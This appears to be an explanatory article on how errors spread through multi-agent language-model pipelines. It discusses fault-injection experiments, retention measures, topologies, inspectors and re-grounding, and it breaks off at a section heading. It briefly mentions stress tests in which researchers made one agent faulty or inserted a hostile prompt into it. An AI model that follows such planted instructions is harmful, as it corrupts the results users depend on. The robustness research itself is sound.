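# How errors spread through multi-agent language-model pipelines, and the case for hardening their structure

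## Multi-agent pipelines and the three kinds of fault

A multi-agent pipeline divides a task among several agents, each a large language model with its own instructions and often its own tools. The agents pass text or data to one another, and the last one produces the answer the user sees. Developers build these pipelines to search the web, write software and handle office work. They usually divide the task so that each agent has an easier job and less text to read. But the division also creates new places for things to go wrong, because an agent that receives a damaged or incomplete message will often carry on as if it were sound.

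How far an error spreads depends partly on the language model and partly on how the system is arranged. An engineer who wants fewer wrong answers can switch to a better model, or keep the model and change the arrangement, for example by adding a check, giving an agent more to read or sending a message by a second route. The second approach is called structural hardening. Most experiments on the subject date from 2025 and 2026, and many used small or mid-sized open models, so their figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

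### Nodes, handoffs and topologies

For example, a small pipeline might price cable for a building contractor. The building plan lists "1,000 feet, two runs", and cable costs €5 a metre. A unit converter turns the feet into metres and passes on "304.8 metres, two runs". Three analysts each receive that message and separately work out the price, 2 × 304.8 × 5 = €3,048. A writer then collects the three prices and reports the majority figure.

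Each step of such a system is a node, whether or not it is an agent. The converter could be a language model or a few lines of ordinary code, and steps that route, summarise or reformat messages are nodes too. A handoff is a message that one node passes to another. The cable system has five nodes and six handoffs, three from the converter to the analysts and three from the analysts to the writer.

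Researchers usually draw a pipeline as a directed graph, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the second can read the first one's output. Gong, Gao and colleagues (2026) use this description in *Locating and Closing Information Gaps in Multi-Agent Systems* and point out that, as a consequence, a node forwards its answer but not the material it read to produce that answer. In the cable system, the writer receives three prices but no lengths, and the analysts receive the converter's message but not the plan.

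A pipeline's topology is the pattern of who receives whose output. In a chain, each node reads only the output of the node before it. In a star, a central node exchanges messages with all the others, which do not communicate with each other. In a hierarchy, a top node hands work to the nodes below it, which may pass parts of it further down. In a mesh, every node can read every other node's output. The cable system is a short chain whose middle step has three parallel copies.

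Many products have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, where code written in advance fixes the path, from agents in a stricter sense, where the model decides what to do next. The cable system is a workflow. If it had an orchestrator, one model would read the plan, decide that the length needed converting, brief the converter, receive its reply and then brief the analysts. Every handoff would pass through the orchestrator, so the topology would be a star.

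Papers do not always use the names of topologies in the same way. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "flat" for a group in which every pair of agents exchanges messages. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a chain with an extra branch that carries the worker's evidence straight to the final decision. A finding about "flat" systems in one paper may therefore not apply to those in the other.

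### Fault, error and failure

The terms fault, error and failure come from dependability engineering, the study of how computer systems keep working when parts of them malfunction. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the cause of an error, an error as an incorrect part of the system's state, and a failure as the event in which the service delivered to the user departs from correct service. In a pipeline, the fault is whatever causes a node to produce wrong content, the error is that content, and the failure is a wrong final result.

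Suppose someone has swapped two digits in the converter's factor, so that it multiplies by 0.3408 instead of 0.3048. The wrong factor is the fault, the message "340.8 metres, two runs" is the error, and the quote of €3,408 that reaches the contractor is the failure.

A fault does not always lead to an error, nor an error to a failure. The wrong factor stays dormant as long as every plan is in metres. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error reaches the user depends on the system's structure, above all any redundancy in it, and on its behaviour, since the system may never need the wrong content or may overwrite it in time. If a single analyst mistakenly arrives at €3,480, the other two outvote it and the quote is still right.

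The vote does not protect against the converter's error, because all three analysts start from the same wrong length and agree. This is a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent nodes fail together for the same reason. It also shows that nodes differ in structural influence, which is how much the final result changes when one node fails and everything else stays the same.

Nothing in the unanimous quote of €3,408 would alert the contractor. Researchers who study language-model agents usually call this a silent failure. In the older literature, Avižienis and colleagues call it an "unsignaled failure" and reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing.

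The same paper describes how errors pass between components. When component A delivers something incorrect to component B, the event is a failure of A but an external fault for B, so the term depends on which component is being described. Below, "failure" always means a wrong result of the whole system, and a wrong handoff is called an error.

### Omission, input noise and local error

Faults in a pipeline fall into three kinds, according to where the trouble starts.

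Input noise is damage to what enters the system, such as misspellings, scanning errors or shifted table columns. If the scanner turns "1,000 feet" into "7,000 feet", every node can do its work perfectly and the quote will still come to €21,336.

An omission occurs when a node or handoff leaves out needed content. If the converter passes on "304.8 metres" but drops "two runs", the analysts price one run and the contractor gets a quote of €1,524, even though everything in the converter's message is true. Zhou and colleagues study messages like this, which have lost required evidence but still have a valid format, so nothing obvious would cause the software to reject them. The topology can also lack a needed handoff. In Gong and colleagues' example of a travel planner, one agent finds a flight with a stop in a third country while another checks the visa rules. No handoff connects the two, so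 the visa agent applies the rules for a direct flight and the itinerary lacks a transit visa.

A local error is wrong content that a node produces from correct input, as when the converter multiplies by the wrong factor or an analyst makes a multiplication mistake. Despite its name, it counts as a fault because every later node receives it from outside.

An omission or a local error leaves the original plan intact, so an analyst with access to it could find the words "two runs" or redo the conversion. After a scanning error, the system's only copy of the plan is wrong, so rereading it will not help, although a node might still flag 7,000 feet as a strange length for a small building.

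### How errors add up along a chain

The standard argument that long pipelines are fragile multiplies the success rates of their stages. If each of five stages goes wrong 5% of the time, and the final result is right only when every stage is right, the system succeeds 0.95⁵ = 77.4% of the time and fails on more than one task in five. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses the same formula for longer runs. At 99% accuracy per step, ten steps succeed 90.4% of the time and a hundred steps 36.6%.

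This calculation treats every error as permanent. Now let each later stage repair an inherited error half the time. Write e for the probability that the content is wrong after a given stage. The next stage can pass on wrong content in two ways: it inherits an error and leaves it in place (probability 0.5e), or it inherits sound content and spoils it (probability 0.05(1 − e)). The new error probability is therefore

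e′ = 0.5e + 0.05(1 − e),

starting from e = 0.05 after the first stage.

| After stage | Chance of being right, no repair | Chance of being right, half of inherited errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.917 |
| 4 | 0.815 | 0.913 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.911 |

The difference grows with the length of the chain. The chance of a correct result falls to 0.36 after twenty stages without repair, whereas with repair it levels off near 0.909, where repairs and new errors balance. If stages repair only one inherited error in ten, the chance is 0.81 after five stages and falls towards 0.67 in a very long chain.

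The recurrence needs two rates, one for correcting wrong content and one for corrupting right content. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures both for operations on a model's answers. It also notes that Liu and Meng independently use the same rates in a two-state model of repeated self-revision, which has the same form as the equation above.

Both calculations assume that the stages are equally reliable, that they go wrong independently, and that there is only one kind of error. Real pipelines can depart from all three assumptions. Converting feet to metres is easier than reading a building plan. A confusing plan may cause errors at several stages at once. A misspelt word may be easier to correct than a missing clause.

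The evidence on independence is mixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product formula only as a baseline, since recovery and dependence can move the true figure well above or below it. In one of its examples, 90.5% of edits by SWE-agent, a coding agent running on GPT-4, eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did so after a failed edit. Failed edits may make later failures more likely, or they may cluster on hard tasks, and observational data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

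*Planner-as-Router* (2026) studies systems that assign a model to each step. It compares measured success rates with the product formula, which multiplies the accuracies of the separate steps to predict the success of the whole workflow. For one configuration, the formula predicted 77.5% success, but the workflow achieved 25.0%. For another, it predicted 43.1%, and the workflow achieved 27.8%. These results come from a small pilot with an acknowledged confound, so they are better evidence that the formula can be badly wrong than of how wrong it usually is.

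The formula also has some support from *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026), a single-author preprint that examined 1,012 annotated runs of five multi-agent frameworks. If each handoff of instructions goes off-target independently with probability q, the chance of at least one such problem in h handoffs is 1 − (1 − q)ʰ, which rises with h. Misalignment did rise with the number of handoffs, and the estimate of q was about one in sixteen. However, only two of the frameworks had enough variation in h to test the relationship, and the trend was clear in just one.

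The repair rate is even harder to guess, because a stage has to detect an error and then correct it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports detection rates of 1.3% to 21% across multi-stage pipelines. When a stage revised an answer to a non-trivial problem, the new answer was wrong more than half the time. If those rates held in the five-stage chain, the repair rate would be around 0.1 at best, far below the 0.5 assumed in the table.

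A stronger model does not necessarily remove the difficulty. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. From a clean start, Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When placed in the middle of its own failed runs without a warning, it recognised only 7.8% to 18.5% of the inherited errors. Across the agents tested, recognising an error rarely led to recovery. Each agent inherited its own earlier steps, so the figures do not transfer directly to handoffs between agents. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave later stages the original problem to read in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, and found that repair also depends on what a stage can see. Repair rates therefore have to be measured for each model in each arrangement.

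### Fault injection and retention

Experimenters measure it by fault injection, in which they introduce a chosen fault and compare the run with one that lacks that fault. Engineers have long done this to processors, networks and cloud services, because many faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

An experimenter can introduce errors into a multi-agent pipeline in two main places, an agent's instructions and its messages. Huang and colleagues use both. Their first method rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes subtle mistakes while still doing its job. This is simple, but the agent does not always make the intended mistakes. Their second method intercepts and alters the agent's messages, which lets the experimenter set what share of messages to damage and how much of each.

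The standard summary of the result is retention, the system's accuracy with the fault divided by its accuracy without it. Suppose the cable system prices 80 of 100 plans correctly. The experimenter then reruns the same plans, deleting one needed detail from the converter's message each time, and the system prices 48 correctly. Retention is 48/80 = 0.60. A second system might price 50 correctly without the fault and 40 with it, a retention of 0.80. It loses a smaller share of its accuracy, but it still prices fewer plans correctly with the fault than the first system does. Reports of retention should therefore include both accuracies.

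The comparison run also has to use the same pipeline, without the fault. Bu and colleagues injected a wrong first step into a four-stage pipeline running Qwen3-14B, an open model, and let the three later stages reread the original problem. This pipeline solved 60% of 120 arithmetic problems with the fault and 86.7% without it, so retention was 0.69. Without rereading, the fault-free pipeline solved only 56.7%. Dividing by that score would give 1.06 and hide the harm from the fault, because rereading raised the score by more than the fault lowered it.

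Zhou and colleagues report a related measure, the share of tasks that fail under the fault among those where the matched clean run succeeded. It can differ from the loss that retention implies. In the cable example, the 48 correct prices might include 44 that the system also got right without the fault and 4 that it got right only by luck. Retention implies a loss of 40%, but the system has lost 36 of its original 80 successes, or 45%.

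Either measure requires two further precautions. First, the experimenter should confirm that each fault was injected. Zhou and colleagues scheduled 16,200 faulted runs in their main experiment, but excluded 318 that never reached the point of injection. Second, the experimenter should check how much results vary between identical runs. When Bu and colleagues repeated their Qwen3-14B runs at the setting meant to minimise randomness, up to 4 of 120 answers changed between right and wrong, so a drop of that size under a fault would be weak evidence that the fault did harm.

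Retention describes what happens once a fault is present. How often the fault occurs in normal use is measured separately. At a retention of 0.60, the cable system loses about a third of a percentage point of accuracy if the converter drops a needed detail from one plan in a hundred, and 16 points if it drops one from half of the plans.

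## One faulty agent in differently organised teams

Fault injection can also compare topologies, by putting the same kind of fault into differently organised teams and measuring which loses the most performance. Huang and colleagues (first released in 2024, then published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025) found that chains lose the most. But another experiment from 2025 found that a chain resists errors best, and the results of a third study favour a central coordinator.

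### Six systems with one faulty agent

Huang and colleagues sorted six existing multi-agent systems into three groups. In the linear group, work moves one way along a chain. MetaGPT imitates a software company with five roles, and Self-collaboration passes work from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In the flat group, agents exchange messages in both directions. Camel pairs an agent that gives instructions with one that carries them out, while SPP has one model play between two and five characters. The hierarchical group mixes one-way and two-way links. In MAD, two debaters argue and a judge decides; AgentVerse recruits a team of four that includes a solver and a critic.

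The systems worked on 164 Python programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 ambiguous sentences to translate, and 80 pairs of chatbot answers to compare. All scores run from 0 to 100. Self-collaboration and SPP only write code, so they did only the programming problems.

In each system, the experimenters made one agent faulty without warning the others. They always chose an agent that does the main work, such as MetaGPT's engineer or one of MAD's debaters. They either rewrote its instructions or altered its messages. When altering messages, they by default replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences in each one with plausible but wrong ones. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

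Averaged over both models and both methods, the linear systems lost 23.7 points, falling from 61.4 to 37.7 (a retention of 0.61). The flat systems lost 10.5 points, falling from 60.9 to 50.4 (0.83), and the hierarchical systems lost 5.5, falling from 60.4 to 54.9 (0.91). The paper's abstract gives these losses as percentages, but they are points on the 100-point scale. Programming scores fell most, by an average of 22.6 points, compared with 9.9 in arithmetic, 5.4 in comparing answers and 4.7 in translation.

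### What protected the hierarchical systems

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's resilience to the agent at the top, which sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same job. This explanation supports redundancy as much as hierarchy. If one of MAD's debaters is faulty, the judge still receives a sound answer from the other, whereas MetaGPT has no second version of the code if its engineer is faulty. A hierarchy whose top agent received each part of the work from only one subordinate would lack this protection.

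The scores of the individual systems support this reading. The table gives their programming results on GPT-3.5, with altered messages.

| System | Group | Faulty agent | Score without fault | Score with fault | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Linear | Engineer | 50.0 | 26.8 | 0.54 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | Coder | 76.2 | 40.9 | 0.54 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | 62.2 | 29.3 | 0.47 |
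| SPP | Flat | Programmer | 65.2 | 34.8 | 0.53 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | Debater | 62.2 | 53.7 | 0.86 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | 72.6 | 49.4 | 0.68 |

On this task, the flat systems did no better than the linear ones, and AgentVerse lost as many points as MetaGPT. Only MAD, which uses two rival answers and a judge, stood out from the rest. On the other three tasks, MetaGPT is the only linear system and Camel the only flat one. The headline figures therefore compare a few systems that differ in their roles and instructions as well as their topology.

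In a cleaner comparison in the paper's appendix, Huang and colleagues gave the arithmetic task to two teams of four GPT-3.5 agents, a star with a leader and three workers, and a mesh. The star's score fell from 36% to 30% with rewritten instructions and to 28% with altered messages. The mesh's fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. This also favours a central agent, but the test had only 50 questions, and the mesh lost just one more correct answer than the star with rewritten instructions and two more with altered messages.

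The hierarchical group also lost the fewest points on Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. With rewritten instructions, it lost 9.2 points, compared with 37.8 for the flat group and 61.9 for the linear group. With altered messages, the hierarchical group lost 20.5 points, the linear group 35.1 and the flat group 40.2. The evidence that hierarchical systems do best is therefore stronger than the evidence for how the other two rank.

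The loss also depends on which agent is faulty. Programming scores fell further when the experimenters rewrote the instructions of agents that direct others than when they rewrote those of the agents being directed. MetaGPT scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty engineer, and Camel scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant. The main experiment never damaged MAD's judge, so the 5.5-point loss is for a hierarchy with a faulty worker, and a faulty judge could do much more harm.

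Errors that are easy to notice usually do less damage. Self-collaboration, which runs its code through a compiler, scored 75.6 when the injected errors broke the code's syntax, almost the same as without a fault. Across the six systems, raising the share of damaged messages from 20% to 60% cut the average programming score from 60.6 to 47.5. Raising the damage within each affected message by the same amount cut it only to 53.8, probably because a badly damaged message prompts other agents to ask for corrections. These requests occasionally fix older mistakes too, and some systems scored higher with the fault than without it. Reassuring text can discourage such requests. In one example, a comment claiming a bug had been fixed led all six systems to accept code that was still wrong.

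### The challenger and the inspector

Huang and colleagues tested two repairs. The challenger is an added instruction that allows every agent to dispute what it receives. Many agents stick to their assigned job even when the underlying model could spot another agent's mistake. The inspector is an extra agent that intercepts every message, then checks and corrects it before passing it on. An inspector has less to check the messages against if it can't also read the original problem.

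These are the programming scores of Self-collaboration on GPT-3.5:

| Condition | No repair | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten instructions | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

In its best case, the system regained 96.4% of the accuracy it had lost to a faulty agent. The paper's abstract inaccurately describes this as a recovery of "up to 96.4%" of the errors made by faulty agents. In that case, rewritten instructions lowered the score by 32.9 points, and the two repairs together restored 31.7 of them. The system solved 125 of 164 problems without the fault, 71 with it and 123 after the repairs. With altered messages, the two repairs regained 93% of the loss. Either repair alone regained between 76% and 95%, depending on the fault.

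In the top row of the table, where no fault was injected, the system failed on 39 problems, and adding both repairs raised its score by the equivalent of one problem. The repairs reversed nearly all the harm from the injected errors but hardly any of the system's ordinary failures. Some of those problems may have been too hard for GPT-3.5. A model may also notice errors injected into otherwise good code more easily than its own mistakes. In either case, 96.4% is a poor guide to how many ordinary errors an inspector would remove.

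### Removing links from a fully connected team

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the agents the same and changes only the links between them, whereas a comparison of existing products changes many things at once. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Messages ran forwards within each round, so in the fully connected team each agent read the answers of all the agents before it. Starting from that team, the researchers removed links at random until only a chain remained.

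For each topology, they took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, made one agent give a wrong answer, and recorded whether the team's final answer became wrong too. Their score for a topology is the average over agents of

flip / √d,

where flip is 1 if the final answer changed and 0 if it did not, and d is the number of links the agent has. The chain's score was up to 19% lower than that of the fully connected team.

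The 19% is a fall in a weighted score, not in the number of overturned answers. In a fully connected team of six, every agent has five links, so each flip counts for 1/√5 = 0.45. In a chain, an agent has one or two links, so a flip counts for 1 or 0.71. Each flip therefore adds more to the chain's score than to the full team's. If Shen and colleagues applied the formula as printed and the 19% is a relative fall, an agent's error overturned the answer at most about half as often in the chain as in the full team (0.81 × 0.447 / 0.707 = 0.51).

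Having fewer links also blocks useful information. The experimenters gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the team had got wrong. The fully connected team switched from wrong to right 10.5% more often than the chain. Accuracy on ordinary questions was highest with an intermediate number of links, but the differences were small. In a separate test with five GPT-3.5 agents and 1,000 questions, the chain answered 63.3% correctly and the fully connected team 61.8%. A program that Shen and colleagues trained to choose the links for each question reached 65.5%.

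The chain looks fragile in another experiment from the same paper. When the experimenters inserted a hostile prompt into one agent of a GPT-4o team, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy, while the team with chosen links lost 1.24%. The two experiments used different models, and the second had a summarising agent write the final answer after three rounds. The faulty agent's position may also matter, since an error can influence only the agents that come later in the chain, but the first experiment averaged its results over positions.

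### What "error amplification" measures

A much larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), is the source of a widely repeated claim that independent agents amplify errors 17-fold. A Google Research post with the same title (Kim and Liu, 2026) described an earlier version with 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement and a benchmark. The latest version has 260, from nine models and six benchmarks, whose tasks include web research, financial analysis, planning and software engineering.

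The study compares a single agent with four kinds of team. In the independent team, three agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents. The decentralised team is a mesh whose members debate. The hybrid team is organised like the centralised one, but its agents also have some direct exchanges with each other.

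The paper defines error amplification in two ways. The task-level measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which the paper puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. The trace-level measure uses the text agents produce, as recorded in each run, to estimate how much extra work their coordination failures cause. With the single agent set to 1, this measure is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised.

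InfoQ (2026), a software news site, reported that independent agents can amplify errors by up to about 17 times "when mistakes propagate unchecked". Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single-agent failure rate of 53.4%. The 17-fold figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong results, because 17 times the single-agent rate would exceed 100%. Centralised teams failed on 53.7% of tasks, about the same as a single agent, and decentralised teams did slightly better at 52.3%.

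The trace-level figure was also not a statistically significant predictor of success once the analysis accounted for other features of the systems (p = 0.66). The paper attributes the differences between arrangements mainly to efficiency and overhead. Nobody injected a fault in this study, so its figures don't directly measure retention. The best arrangement varied with the task. Compared with a single agent, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher on financial analysis but 50.3% lower on a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before.

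### Which topology is safest

| Study | Fault | Tasks | Main models | Measure | Best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Plausible errors from one agent | Programming, arithmetic, translation, comparing answers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Points lost | Hierarchical best, linear worst |
| Shen and colleagues | Wrong answer from one agent | Multiple-choice questions | GPT-3.5 | Overturned answers, weighted by links | Chain best, fully connected worst |
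| *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* | None injected | Six benchmarks for agents | GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5, with smaller variants | Extra work from coordination failures | Centralised best, independent worst |

The sharpest disagreement is over the chain, and it comes mostly from two different uses of the word. In Huang and colleagues' chains, one agent writes the code and later agents review or test it. In Shen and colleagues' chain, every agent receives the original question and can answer it alone. Messages from its neighbours are extra advice, so removing a link removes a possible source of error but nothing the agent needs.

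In the cable-pricing system from earlier, the analysts depend on the converter for the length, so they could not work if that link were cut. If each analyst instead read the building plan and did the whole calculation, they would not need messages from each other, and sending fewer messages would give them fewer chances to copy a mistake. A chain's robustness can therefore depend on whether its agents can redo each other's work.

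The case for a central agent has more support, but the two studies that favour it measure different things. Both are consistent with the idea that an agent needs to compare the answers. MAD's judge does this, and the independent teams, which had no such comparison, had the lowest success rate. Debate can also let agents compare answers, which may be why the decentralised teams succeeded about as often as the centralised ones. *Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also recommends sparse or hierarchical links, but to prevent leaks of private information. All these rankings could change if several agents failed from the same cause.

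Both injection experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated them on models from 2026. The scaling study tested GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models on web research, again without injecting faults. Centralised teams scored higher than the single agent with all three models. Independent teams scored lower than the single agent with GPT-5.2 (35% against 45%) but slightly higher with both Gemini models.

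A stronger model does not guarantee smaller losses. When Huang and colleagues rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make mistakes the others would miss, their linear systems lost 17.4 points on GPT-3.5 and 37.1 on GPT-4o. The faulty agent also ran on the stronger model, which followed those instructions better.

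## A wrong first step in a four-stage mathematics pipeline

A chain may resist errors better when its agents can redo each other's work. Bu and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by putting a wrong number into the first stage of a mathematics pipeline and varying how many later stages could also read the original problem. They call the property they varied re-derivability, meaning how far a stage can reconstruct the information it needs from the original problem. In the cable-pricing system, an analyst has more re-derivability when it can read the building plan than when it has only the converter's message.

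The idea comes from work on the memory of a single agent. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) argues that a later correction works only if the memory still holds the material the agent needs to recompute its answer. Kwon expects a model's strength to matter most when only part of that material survives, because even a weak model can recompute the answer from all of it and even a strong one can't from none.

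### The stages and the fault

The first stage extracts the quantities from a word problem, the second sets up the calculation, the third computes it, and the fourth formats the answer. In the strict version of the pipeline, each stage after the first reads only the message from the stage before it.

On every problem, the experimenters inserted a false intermediate step and an answer line with a wrong value into the first stage's message. They then gave the original problem to none, one, two or all three of the later stages, starting with the second stage, which receives the faulty message. Giving a later stage the original problem along with the handoff is called re-grounding.

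Each version worked on the same 120 problems from GSM-Hard, a harder rewrite of a set of grade-school word problems. The models were Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B, which are all open and small by current standards. The experimenters disabled thinking, so the models did not reason at length before answering.

### Matched and deployed retention

Bu and colleagues ran every version of the pipeline with and without the fault. Matched retention, the measure used so far, compares the two runs of one version. Deployed retention divides a version's accuracy with the fault by the accuracy of the strict pipeline without it, which is what a developer would have been running before the repair.

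| Model | Strict, no fault | Strict, fault | Retention | Re-grounded, no fault | Re-grounded, fault | Matched retention | Deployed retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 56.7% | 20.8% | 0.368 | 86.7% | 60.0% | 0.692 | 1.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.2% | 20.0% | 0.289 | 80.8% | 57.5% | 0.711 | 0.831 |
| Phi-4 | 83.3% | 19.2% | 0.230 | 82.5% | 58.3% | 0.707 | 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.667 | 38.3% | 36.7% | 0.957 | 1.833 |

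"Re-grounded" here means that all three later stages had the problem. For the strict pipeline, the two kinds of retention are the same.

The fault reduced Qwen3-14B's correct answers from 68 to 25 in the strict pipeline and from 104 to 72 with re-grounding. Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 showed the same pattern, keeping less than a third of their accuracy in the strict pipeline and about 70% with re-grounding.

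Llama's deployed retention is 1.833, which is the 44 correct answers it gave with re-grounding and the fault divided by the 24 it gave with neither. Deployed retention indicates whether the repaired pipeline would do as well under the fault as the old one does without it, but it can't measure how much harm the fault does.

Matched retention can fall even when a model gets more answers right under the fault, because it divides that number by the fault-free score. When Qwen3-14B went from one re-grounded stage to two, its correct answers under the fault rose from 64 to 72, but its fault-free score rose faster, from 84 to 104, so matched retention fell from 0.762 to 0.692.

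Llama-3.1-8B has the highest matched retention in the table, but we can't use that figure to judge how much a fault harms this pipeline. With Llama, the strict version of the pipeline solved only 24 problems without the fault and 16 with it. With so few successes, the 95% interval for retention runs from 0.41 to 1.00, so the fault may have done no harm. A single direct call to the same model solved 62 problems, so splitting the task had already lost most of the correct answers that the fault could have affected. Bu and colleagues also built a three-stage pipeline (understand, solve, answer) in which Llama did about as well as in a single call, and its retention under the same fault was only 0.232.

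Some of the gain from re-grounding can come from making up for problems other than the fault. On Phi-4, the gain came from repairing the fault, since re-grounding added 39.2 points with the fault and took away 0.8 without it. On Qwen3-14B, it added 39.2 points with the fault and 30.0 without it, and the difference between those gains is too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the Qwen3-14B gain made up for a weakness in the four-stage design. In the three-stage pipeline, which lacked this weakness, Qwen3-14B gained 43.3 points with the fault and nothing without it.

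The significance tests add little to these figures, because Bu and colleagues wrote their analysis plan on 12 September 2026, after tabulating the main results for all four models earlier that day. They don't describe the plan as pre-registered. The size of the effect is better evidence. Re-grounding added between 28 and 47 correct answers under the fault, far more than the handful that changed between identical runs. It did not restore the pipelines completely, since none of the three informative models reached the plan's target of 0.9 for matched retention.

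### Blanking out the problem

A re-grounded stage has a longer prompt, and the extra length alone might have helped. To check, Bu and colleagues gave the later stages a copy of the problem with blanks in place of some or all of the words, which removed content but kept the number of word slots the same.

With every word in the copy of the problem blanked, Qwen3-14B solved 23 problems under the fault, about the same as the 25 it solved with no copy. Its accuracy relative to the fully re-grounded, fault-free pipeline rose with the share of visible words, from 0.221 with none to 0.433 with half and 0.692 with all of them. Accuracy rose in the same way on the other models. The gain came from the problem's content rather than the prompt's length, since the blanked and complete prompts differed in length by less than 10%. On Phi-4, the blanked prompt was slightly longer but gave a ratio of 0.222,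 compared with 0.707 for the complete prompt.

Another control helps to explain why re-grounding left part of the harm in place. The experimenters replaced the faulty message with digit-free filler of the same length and left the problem visible to all three later stages. Phi-4 solved 82.5% of the problems with the filler and 58.3% with the faulty message, so the wrong value was worse for it than no information. But Qwen3-14B solved 40.8% with the filler and 60.0% with the faulty message, probably because it was still using something in that message. The other two models showed no clear difference.

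### Inspectors with and without the problem

Huang and colleagues tested an inspector that could read the chat history, and they never varied what it could read. Their results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from adding a second reader and how much came from the information it had. Bu and colleagues compared a blind inspector, which reviews the work without the original problem, with a grounded one, which has it.

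| Model | Fault, no inspector | Fault, blind inspector | Fault, grounded inspector | No fault, no inspector | No fault, blind inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 20.8% | 81.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 77.5% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4 | 18.3% | 17.5% | 78.3% | 82.5% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 5.8% | 41.7% | 20.0% | 6.7% |

(Some baselines differ slightly from those in the earlier table because they come from separate runs.)

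When the fault was present, the blind inspector did not change the outcome of any problem on either Qwen model. When it was added to pipelines with no fault, Phi-4 lost 23 correct answers and Llama lost 16. Apparently, a reviewer with nothing to check the work against can cause a fault-free pipeline to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

The grounded inspector beat the blind one by 36 to 61 points. On Qwen3-14B it reached 98 correct answers, while one direct call to that model, without the pipeline, reached 100. This suggests the inspector was largely solving the problem again. That works when the whole task fits in one prompt and one call can solve it. The result is much weaker evidence about an inspector for a month of company emails or a large codebase, where rereading everything would defeat the purpose of dividing the work.

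### Sending the whole history instead

Bu and colleagues also tried giving each stage the output of every earlier stage, but not the problem, and this did not provide the same protection. Without the fault, the change raised Qwen3-14B from 68 correct answers to 94. With the fault, the model rose only from 25 to 26, and the other three models did slightly or considerably worse than when each stage read a single message.

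The wrong value is in the first message, so a full history passes it directly to every later stage. Adding the original problem to that history raised matched retention back to between 0.66 and 0.71. Retention therefore depends heavily on whether the history begins with the user's request or with the first agent's summary of it.

This also affects how far the results for strict handoffs apply to real products. According to Bu and colleagues, no widely used framework limits each agent to its predecessor's message by default, and ChatDev, which simulates a software company, passes on the task as well. Strict handoffs are more likely where a developer has deliberately kept each agent's input short, or where an agent isn't allowed to see the original request because of its role.

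### Which stage to re-ground

Nearly all the benefit came from the first re-grounded stage, which receives the faulty message directly. The table shows accuracy under the fault.

| Model | No stage | One stage | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 55.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 19.2% | 53.3% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3% | 25.8% | 33.3% | 36.7% |

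This is probably because a stage that can reread the problem often passes on sound content, so later stages have little to repair. On Qwen3-14B, this first step added about 60 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) per problem to a pipeline that used about 918. The other two re-grounded stages added another 156 tokens and produced 8 more correct answers, all from the second.

Changing the topology brought no comparable gain. Bu and colleagues built 30 topologies for Qwen3-14B, tested them on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and compared three ways of choosing among them. Topologies found by a search that took robustness into account had an average retention of 0.985 on held-out data, compared with 0.990 for a search for accuracy alone and 0.991 for random selection.

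This null result shows that a search for robust topologies can find no improvement when the candidates are all about equally robust. It does not show that topology is unimportant, because retention was already close to 1, leaving little to improve, and in four of the topologies the injected fault never reached another stage. The test also used different faults from the main experiment.

### One direct call

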